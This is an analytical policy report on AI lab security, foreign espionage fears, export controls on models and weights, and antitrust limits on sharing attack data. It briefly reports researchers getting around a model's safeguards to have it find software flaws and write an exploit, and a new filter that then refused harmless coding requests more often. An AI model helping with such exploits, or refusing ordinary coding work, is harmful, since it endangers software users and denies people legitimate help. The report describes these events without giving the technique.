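Neither count measures secrecy directly. Conferences have grown, so companies could publish as many papers as before and still account for a smaller share. Companies can also announce results on their own websites, or publish papers that leave out the detail a rival would need. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that the papers companies still publish describe their data and code more fully than before. It suggests that companies may be publishing work that no longer gives them an edge, which would mean the valuable results go unpublished.

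Developers have given both competition and safety as reasons for publishing less. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The current and former researchers the newspaper interviewed mostly described a company trying not to help its rivals. DeepMind, however, told House lawmakers in 2023 that concern about China had made it rethink publication.

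No study appears to have measured how much of the change is due to rivals and how much to foreign spies. Competition probably explains most of it, since the people involved mention it more often and an American rival can use a published method at least as quickly as a Chinese one. Companies also have a reason to describe commercial secrecy as a security measure, because that sounds better to their researchers and to Congress.

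### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018, was the government's largest recent attempt to stop leaks from American research. Its stated aim was to counter Chinese economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but the department never defined which cases counted as part of the initiative. MIT Technology Review compiled its own database of 77 cases by December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly scientists' alleged failure to disclose Chinese jobs or funding.

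Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. That rate makes the programme look weaker than it was, because many defendants were in China and never came to court. Prosecutors did much better in espionage cases than in those against academics.

| Defendant | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu, Chinese intelligence officer | Tried to steal GE Aviation's engine technology | Jury convicted him in 2021; 20 years in prison |
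| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lied about a Chinese talent programme and his income from it | Jury convicted him in 2021; two days in jail and six months' home confinement |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hid a post at a Beijing university from NASA | Jury could not agree; judge acquitted him in 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hid Chinese links from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
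| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hid a post at a Chinese university | Jury convicted him on four counts in 2022; judges had overturned all four by 2024 |

Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, was the first of the academics to stand trial. An FBI agent had opened the investigation in 2018 after searching for him online. Agents followed Hu and his son for nearly two years and told his university that he was linked to the Chinese military, a claim the agent admitted in court was false. They found no spying. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud and false statements, because American law bars NASA from funding work with Chinese institutions and he had not reported his Beijing post on some forms.

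Judge Thomas Varlan ruled that no rational jury could find that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university's guidance on the NASA restriction had been unclear. By the time of the ruling, Hu had spent more than a year in home detention and lost his job, though the university later reinstated him.

The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said his review had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had encouraged the belief that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

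*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how widely scientists shared that fear. It surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had felt pressure to leave the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group helped distribute the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it.

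The researchers also tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers, a method less open to that bias. Departures of Chinese-born scientists from American institutions rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Better pay and laboratories in China, as well as the pandemic, could explain part of the rise.

### What the United States would lose

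American AI depends heavily on people who grew up elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 38 percent took their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Most of the rest came from places such as India and Europe. Well over half of these researchers therefore probably came from abroad, although a first degree is an imperfect guide to birthplace and conference authors are not the same group as developers' staff.

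Most leading Chinese researchers in America have so far stayed. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. The study could not count students who chose not to come, and a hostile policy might affect them more than it affects people who already have homes and careers in America.

Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, and a new security rule drives away a tenth of those 380, or 38 people. Even if none takes a file, each remembers which experiments failed and how the company organises its work, and they may lawfully use much of that knowledge elsewhere because it is general skill. If ten of the 38 join Chinese developers, China may gain more know-how from their departure than from the theft the rule was meant to prevent.

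In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They never proved that he had spied. After five years under restrictions, he went to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

A developer can still restrict a few sensitive projects, using the access and vetting rules that apply to all staff. The losses come mainly from rules that make a whole group feel unwelcome.

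### Licences for people and for weights

Export licences are a more formal way to restrict what foreign researchers can see. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese engineer in California might therefore need a licence to work on a chip design that a British colleague could see without one.

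The deemed export rule doesn't treat US citizens, permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding, a permanent resident, from reading Google's files, and it would have treated Hu as Canadian. The rule is therefore a poor guide to loyalty, though it does let officials examine a transfer to a particular country before it happens. Most AI methods aren't on any control list, so developers have mainly had to think about deemed exports when their staff work with advanced chips.

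The Biden administration tried to add model weights to the list in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted chip exports, created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes. The rule exempted openly released weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open one. A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to many countries, but could have kept selling the model's answers.

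The control never operated. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule legally remained in effect a year later, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the matter. The Commerce Department did not remove the rule until 19 November 2026. Category 4E091 was removed with it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, and no entry on the control list now names model weights.

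### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports. On 26 June a second letter relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 only. The change covered organisations on an attached list and certain foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

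| Who wanted to use the models | Licence needed under the 12 June letter? | Mythos 5 after 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident, in the United States | No | No |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Yes, even in its American offices | No |
| Foreign employee of an organisation on the list | Yes | No |
| Anyone else abroad, including in allied countries | Yes | Yes |

In practice everyone lost access, including American customers whom the order did not cover. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no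 warning and no contractual remedy.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). The letter did not give the facts behind this concern. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also produced code that exploited a flaw.

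Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. That evaluation does not appear to be public. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

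Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that the restrictions were being lifted because Anthropic had agreed to address security risks and cooperate with officials.

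The order's legality is still unsettled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the same bureau advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable users send questions and receive answers but never see the weights. Commerce could reply that enough answers allow someone to distil the model, so access amounts to releasing it gradually. A piece in the Harvard Law Review questions this argument, because export rules don't treat giving a foreign person a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

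The law firm also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require licences for every foreign person worldwide. It accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for concern. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, then dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the question, and Commerce could send another such letter at any time.

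Officials issued the order because they feared that foreigners would use the models for hacking. It had little to do with theft, and nobody alleged that Anthropic's staff had leaked anything. Yet for two weeks the order barred the company's foreign researchers from Mythos 5, which some of them had presumably helped to build. To protect the weights, officials could have required licences for the few foreign employees able to copy them, without restricting customers or other staff.

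On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and whether freely downloadable models had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic says that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, from a family of models with downloadable weights, could reproduce both the flaws and the exploit.

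### Does open release make protection pointless?

The House members' question points to a wider objection. Anyone can download capable Chinese models, and the best of them trail the leading closed models by only months. If a foreign intelligence service can get a similar model for free, a developer that spends heavily on guards and isolated networks seems to be protecting very little, and it may also be slowing its own researchers and driving some of them away.

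The objection is strong for ordinary models that are already on sale, and the 2025 weights rule reflected this by exempting any closed model that an open one had overtaken. Open models, unlike protected ones, also let researchers study their workings without a company's permission and let users run them on their own machines, where nobody can switch them off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them to smaller countries as a hedge against another order like June's. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts how American companies have moved between the two approaches, with OpenAI promising openness in 2015, turning to closed models, and later releasing the open gpt-oss models.

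But models described as "similar" can differ greatly in dangerous abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading closed models. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models took full control in about 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which makes the comparison less relevant to paying customers but more relevant to theft, because a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards too.

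Moonshot has since released a better model, and K3 could already break into a weakly defended network. A few months' delay can still give defenders time to use the stronger model to find and fix many flaws before attackers have anything like it. The objection is also weak for unreleased models and for algorithmic secrets, which an open model reveals only in part.

The objection is correct only in that protection eventually stops being worth paying for. A developer can relax its protection of a closed model once an open model matches the closed model's most dangerous abilities, unless the closed model's file would reveal methods the developer still wants to hide.

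### What to publish, delay or withhold

Keeping a method secret reduces security risks only while a hostile state lacks it. Suppose *p* is the chance that the state has neither stolen nor discovered the method, *h* is the harm it could do each month with the published version, and *b* is the monthly benefit of publication to science and defenders. On security grounds, withholding the method makes sense while *p* × *h* is greater than *b*.

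Suppose *h* is $20 million a month and *b* is $4 million. If *p*, the chance that the state still lacks the method, is 50 percent, secrecy prevents $10 million of expected harm a month and is worthwhile. A year later, *p* may be down to 15 percent. Secrecy then prevents only $3 million a month, which is less than *b*, so the developer should publish. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. But if Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every American lab, *p* is close to zero, and refusing to publish mostly keeps the methods from honest researchers.

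In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, chose heavy water instead, which was scarce and slowed them down. But stopping publication can also reveal information. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A developer that suddenly stops publishing on one subject might similarly reveal what it is working on.

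The sensible choice depends on the kind of result:

| Result | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to test models or detect intruders | Publish | Defenders everywhere gain more than attackers do |
| A general method that makes training cheaper | Usually publish within months | Rivals will probably find it soon, so secrecy is mainly commercial |
| A flaw in models or software already in use | Delay until a fix is ready, with a deadline | Most of the harm disappears once people install the fix |
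| A method that makes mass-casualty weapons much easier to build | Withhold, and tell the government | The harm could be enormous and nobody can undo publication |
| Weights with a dangerous ability that no open model has | Withhold, then review regularly | The advantage shrinks as open models catch up |

Openness also affects how hard developers race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that publish every capability finding immediately. A lab then gains no lead from its own research but still bears the danger it adds, so it has less reason to hurry. The result depends on labs publishing everything they find. If only domestic labs share the findings, someone must also keep them from foreign labs, and a secret known to every American lab would be harder to protect than one kept by a single company.

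The people who decide whether to publish research should not all come from the product team, which will worry that every paper helps a competitor. A reviewer can ask authors to record the commercial and security reasons for withholding a result separately, and to set a date for reconsidering the decision. If the security reason no longer applies by then, the company may still withhold the result for commercial reasons, but it should stop citing espionage as the justification.

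## Protection and commercial competition

Developers decide how much to spend on security while competing with companies that sell similar models. A developer that spends heavily may release its next model later than its rivals. If a developer spends little and a foreign state steals its model, much of the damage falls on people who were never its customers. Competition also makes companies reluctant to warn each other about attacks, and it gives those with cheaper Chinese rivals a reason to exaggerate foreign threats.

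### Why a company may spend too little

If a company would bear only a tenth of the damage from a theft, a security upgrade saves it money only when the upgrade costs less than a tenth of the harm it prevents. The table applies this to three successive upgrades, using invented figures. The costs include sales lost through delay.

| Upgrade | Cost | Harm prevented | Company's share of that harm | Who gains overall |
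|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | $5 million | $400 million | $40 million | Company and country |
| Strong controls | $100 million | $500 million | $50 million | Country only |
| Near-military controls | $1 billion | $300 million | $30 million | Nobody |

A company that considered only its own losses would stop at the basic controls, although the strong controls would save the country $400 million more than they cost. It would also reject the near-military controls, which would be the right choice because they cost more than all the harm they prevent. A company may therefore spend too little on security even where the strictest measures would be wasteful.

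A company also can't lose more than it owns, which limits the damages it has reason to fear. An article in Lawfare makes this point about AI accidents, and it also applies to theft. A company worth $20 billion has no more financial reason to prevent $100 billion of harm than to prevent $20 billion. The theft may not even hurt its reputation, because the public may never learn of it, as Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

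Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the main drawback of security is that it slows companies down, because restricting access to weights and methods leaves fewer people to work on each problem. He argues that a measure would be untenable if it halved a company's pace or annoyed its researchers so much that they joined a competitor. He uses the halving as an illustration and says most measures are far less disruptive.

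No frontier developer appears to have published how much it spends on security or how much security delays its work. A rough estimate supports Brundage's view. 100 security staff at $500,000 each would cost a developer $50 million a year. Suppose the developer is usually three months ahead of its rivals and earns an extra $300 million for each month it is ahead. A one-month delay would then cost it six times as much as the team does in a year.

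In 2002 Microsoft stopped most work on Windows so that about 8,500 engineers could look for security problems. Bill Gates wrote that July that the pause had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and had cost more than $100 million. The work concerned flaws in a product rather than theft, but it shows how much pausing development for security can cost. No frontier developer has the market dominance that allowed Microsoft to wait.

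The main economic argument for common rules is that if every rival accepted the same delay, none would lose ground to the others. RAND found that regulators and industry bodies in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care had set common security standards because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough protection. Customers do apply some pressure, but *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a CNAS paper, suggests that their demand for security may depend on how developers make money. A bank with a large contract can insist on outside tests in a way that a monthly subscriber can't. But even the bank cares mostly about its own data, which a developer could guard well while leaving its model weights exposed.

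### What rivals tell each other about attacks

Sharing information is one of the cheapest ways for developers to improve security. It helps because a hacker who gets into one developer through a supplier may try the same supplier's other customers next. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the forum to share information about distillation.

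This cooperation is limited. Chris Meserole, the forum's director, told Congress in June that members had been cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and had not discussed countermeasures. He blamed antitrust law, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the forum, so a copier whom the members detect can move to a company that has received no warning.

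American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but usually weigh the harm and benefit of exchanging information. The American Action Forum cites the case of Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers. The Justice Department alleged that the exchange had helped them raise prices and cut output, and the case ended in a settlement. Developers could share a list of hackers' internet addresses without helping each other set prices. They should leave out of any exchange their records of how much each customer uses a model and what it pays, which could be very useful for that purpose.

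Companies have firmer legal protection when they share information about ordinary hacking. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exchanging certain threat data for security purposes does not break antitrust law. Congress has temporarily extended the law until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. Just Security argues that the law doesn't cover newer AI risks. Someone who distils a model logs in as a customer and queries it, which looks quite different from planting malware.

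Companies also have less official reassurance since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They can still ask for an official opinion, but often wait months for one. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that developers were unsure what information about distillation they could lawfully share, even after they had started sharing it. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, however, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

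Both views can be right, because an exchange may be lawful and still worry a company's lawyers. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses, while a lawyer gets little credit for approving a warning that prevents a theft at another company. But developers that would rather not admit a breach to a rival can also use antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security, whose contributors helped shape a bill on the subject, concedes that competition and personal rivalries may play a part.

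Legal protection alone may achieve little. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, even though the 2015 law was in force throughout.

### Attack data and agreements to slow down

The antitrust argument of autumn 2026 was mostly about a different kind of cooperation, a joint slowdown in AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They accept that a company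 may slow down on its own and object only to a collective decision (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The plaintiffs complain that customers would get less for their money. That argument hardly applies to exchanging hackers' addresses, which doesn't make anyone's model worse or delay it. But the lawsuit shows that customers can sue regardless of the government's view, so a reassuring statement from the Justice Department would only partly protect companies. The plaintiffs also treat public statements made on the same day as signs of an agreement, which may make lawyers nervous about any meeting between rivals. These are still allegations, and no ruling on them appears to have been public as of early December.

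The legal risk rises as companies move from sharing facts to making joint decisions.

| What rivals agree to do | Effect on customers | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange hackers' addresses, malware and methods | None | Low while the 2015 law lasts |
| Exchange false identities and coded versions of suspicious prompts | A wrong match could cost an honest customer an account | Probably low, but less certain |
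| Refuse to serve the same reseller | The reseller loses every major supplier at once | Higher, because it may look like a boycott |
| Delay a release or limit it to trusted partners | Most customers wait | High, because it may look like an agreement to restrict supply |

Developers can reduce the risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately whether to close an account. Separate decisions don't work for limiting releases. Just Security suggests that companies could delay distillation by first offering new models only to trusted partners. But if three companies have similar models, a copier needs access to only one, so all three would have to hold back together.

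The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow down needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers argued that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because it endangered the public, and the Supreme Court refused.

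If ordinary law and some guidance are enough for slowdown agreements, they should be enough for sharing attack data, which restricts competition much less. But the Chamber did not ask about attack data or say how many experts answered.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies exchange information about theft and distillation without telling the government, but would require them to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to delay a model. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The bill does not protect exchanges of price or cost information.

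Senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Neither measure appears to have become law by early December. Congress could pass the information-sharing part on its own, since most of the controversy concerns slowing down.

### Smaller developers and access to government

Large developers can spread the cost of security over more sales. The $50 million team would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Government help could narrow this gap, or widen it if officials mostly talk to the largest companies.

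In August 2026, smaller companies complained about a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House had just presented to leading developers and did not plan to publish. The framework grew out of Trump's June order. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who would count as a "trusted partner" with early access to them. A source told her that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing.

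Anonymous sources say the framework leaves out models with downloadable weights. Developers of these models would face fewer obstacles, but according to the sources, some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that the government mainly wants early notice of new hacking abilities and has good reason to keep some of that information private.

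The framework concerns testing, so a company outside it can still receive a warning about hackers. But a developer that regularly gives officials its unreleased models will get to know people who can help when something goes wrong, while a start-up has to find such people itself. The White House could publish the criteria for taking part and keep only the tests classified. It could also bar companies from advertising that the government has reviewed their models.

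Officials have a good reason to help the largest developers first, because those developers hold the models most worth stealing. That doesn't justify withholding useful general advice from everyone else, since a small company with one valuable training method may be an easier target than OpenAI.

### When a rival takes the secret

American developers also accuse each other of theft. In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files after accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's code and its knowledge of building data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had described what departing employees did without showing misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to amend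 the complaint.

An engineer who copies files for a rival may use the same methods as a spy, and the same monitoring software can catch both. But a trade-secret suit between companies is evidence of espionage only if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. A domestic rival also has far more to lose in court than a foreign government does. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's self-driving company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a dispute over files an engineer had taken. Waymo lost some of its advantage, but the technology stayed with American companies.

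Much knowledge moves between companies legally. California has voided most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an engineer can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. An engineer who has spent six months on an approach that failed can save the new employer much of that time without taking any files. In 2006 the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers changed employers more often in California's technology clusters than in those of other states, which is consistent with the ban making it easier to change jobs.

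This movement probably speeds up progress, but it weakens each company's reason to guard its methods. Suppose five companies know the same method, and each has an independent 10 percent chance a year of losing it to a foreign state. The chance that at least one loses it in a given year is 41 percent. If one company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 2 percent, that chance falls only to 36 percent. If all five do the same, it falls to about 10 percent. Common standards are therefore especially useful for methods that have already spread.

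Allowing non-competes would be a poor alternative. They would slow the movement of knowledge between American companies, but an American court could do little to enforce one against an engineer who had moved to Beijing. They might also lead some researchers to work elsewhere.

### Testing the protectionism charge

Chinese companies offer capable models free or at low prices, so American developers stand to gain when officials treat those models as a threat. In March 2025 OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the government consider banning some Chinese models. Several critics suspect the industry's motives more generally. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*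 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Both criticisms concern agreements to slow development, so they are weak evidence about the threat of theft.

The case for sanctions over distillation combines security and commercial arguments. Just Security argues that developers spend billions on training and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, which they can't do if Chinese companies copy the results and give them away. The loss is real, but the argument resembles an ordinary complaint about unfair trade. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says anyone who makes this complaint should show evidence of underpricing, injury and likely effects, as in other trade disputes.

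Whether the charge is fair depends on the measure, because some cost American developers money and others remove their competitors.

| Measure | What it does for security | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights and research networks | Makes theft harder | Mostly nobody, since the developer pays and may fall behind |
| Sharing data about false accounts | Helps detect copying and other misuse | Companies that receive the data |
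| Sanctions on companies shown to have used false accounts | May deter copying | American developers, and Chinese rivals that did not copy |
| Banning all Chinese open models | Reduces risks from using them, but does little to stop theft | Sellers of closed models, while customers pay more |
| Requiring a licence for every powerful new model | Depends on the conditions | Large companies that can afford the process |

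A security measure should target conduct, such as fraud or hacking, and apply to every company that engages in it. Officials should publish enough evidence for the accused company to respond, and should say what would end the restriction. If a measure applies to a company that has never copied anything, or continues after the copying stops, it probably has another purpose. That purpose can still be a security one. For example, an army might refuse to use any Chinese model because of hidden flaws, but that doesn't justify stopping a business such as a bakery from using one.

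The developers' own behaviour is also evidence. In September 2025 an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company interested only in profit would hesitate to refuse that business, although it might hope for goodwill in Washington in return. But in May 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that its security standard covered. Companies that warn of foreign spies would be more convincing if they paid for outside tests of their defences and published the main results.

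Developers should not use the threat of theft to avoid scrutiny. Toner (2026) told senators that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that helps governments and the public understand AI's risks. A developer can report a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard without publishing the method that produced it.

### Who should pay

The government could pay for security, share it, demand it from suppliers or make it legally easier to cooperate.

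| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Pays for work that helps everyone | May pay for work companies would have done anyway |
| Shared facilities | Splits the fixed cost | Puts several companies' secrets in one place |
| Procurement conditions | Gives companies a commercial reason to improve | Affects only those that want government business |
| Safe harbours | Remove a legal reason not to share | Pay for nothing, and could hide anticompetitive deals |

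Subsidies make the most sense for research that any developer can use. Brundage proposes public money for confidential computing, tax credits for chip companies that develop it sooner, and open software that lets staff use a model without copying its weights. A start-up could adopt that software without hiring the team that wrote it. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Paying for one company's guards is harder to justify, because it mainly helps that company and rewards it for having spent too little before.

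A shared site could let smaller developers afford the highest level of security. If a site cost $1 billion and five companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $200 million. A shared site would also attract more determined attacks, so each company would need separate hardware and an operator that could not read anyone's files. The operator would have to offer space on equal terms, or the largest customer could use its position to keep rivals out.

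Procurement works well when the government itself needs the security. A $200 million contract with a 30 percent profit margin gives a developer reason to spend up to $60 million on meeting its conditions. Brundage suggests announcing in advance that future contracts will take confidential computing into account, which would give chip companies time to develop it. Strict conditions could leave a few large companies as the only bidders. Officials could avoid this by accepting small developers that run their models at an approved shared site.

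Safe harbours cost the least and could start soonest. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that state governments could authorise cooperation themselves, though federal case law generally requires them to actively supervise such arrangements. A federal law limited to attack data would be simpler. It should let any developer join an exchange on reasonable terms, because a warning sent to only six companies leaves their smaller rivals exposed to the same attacker.
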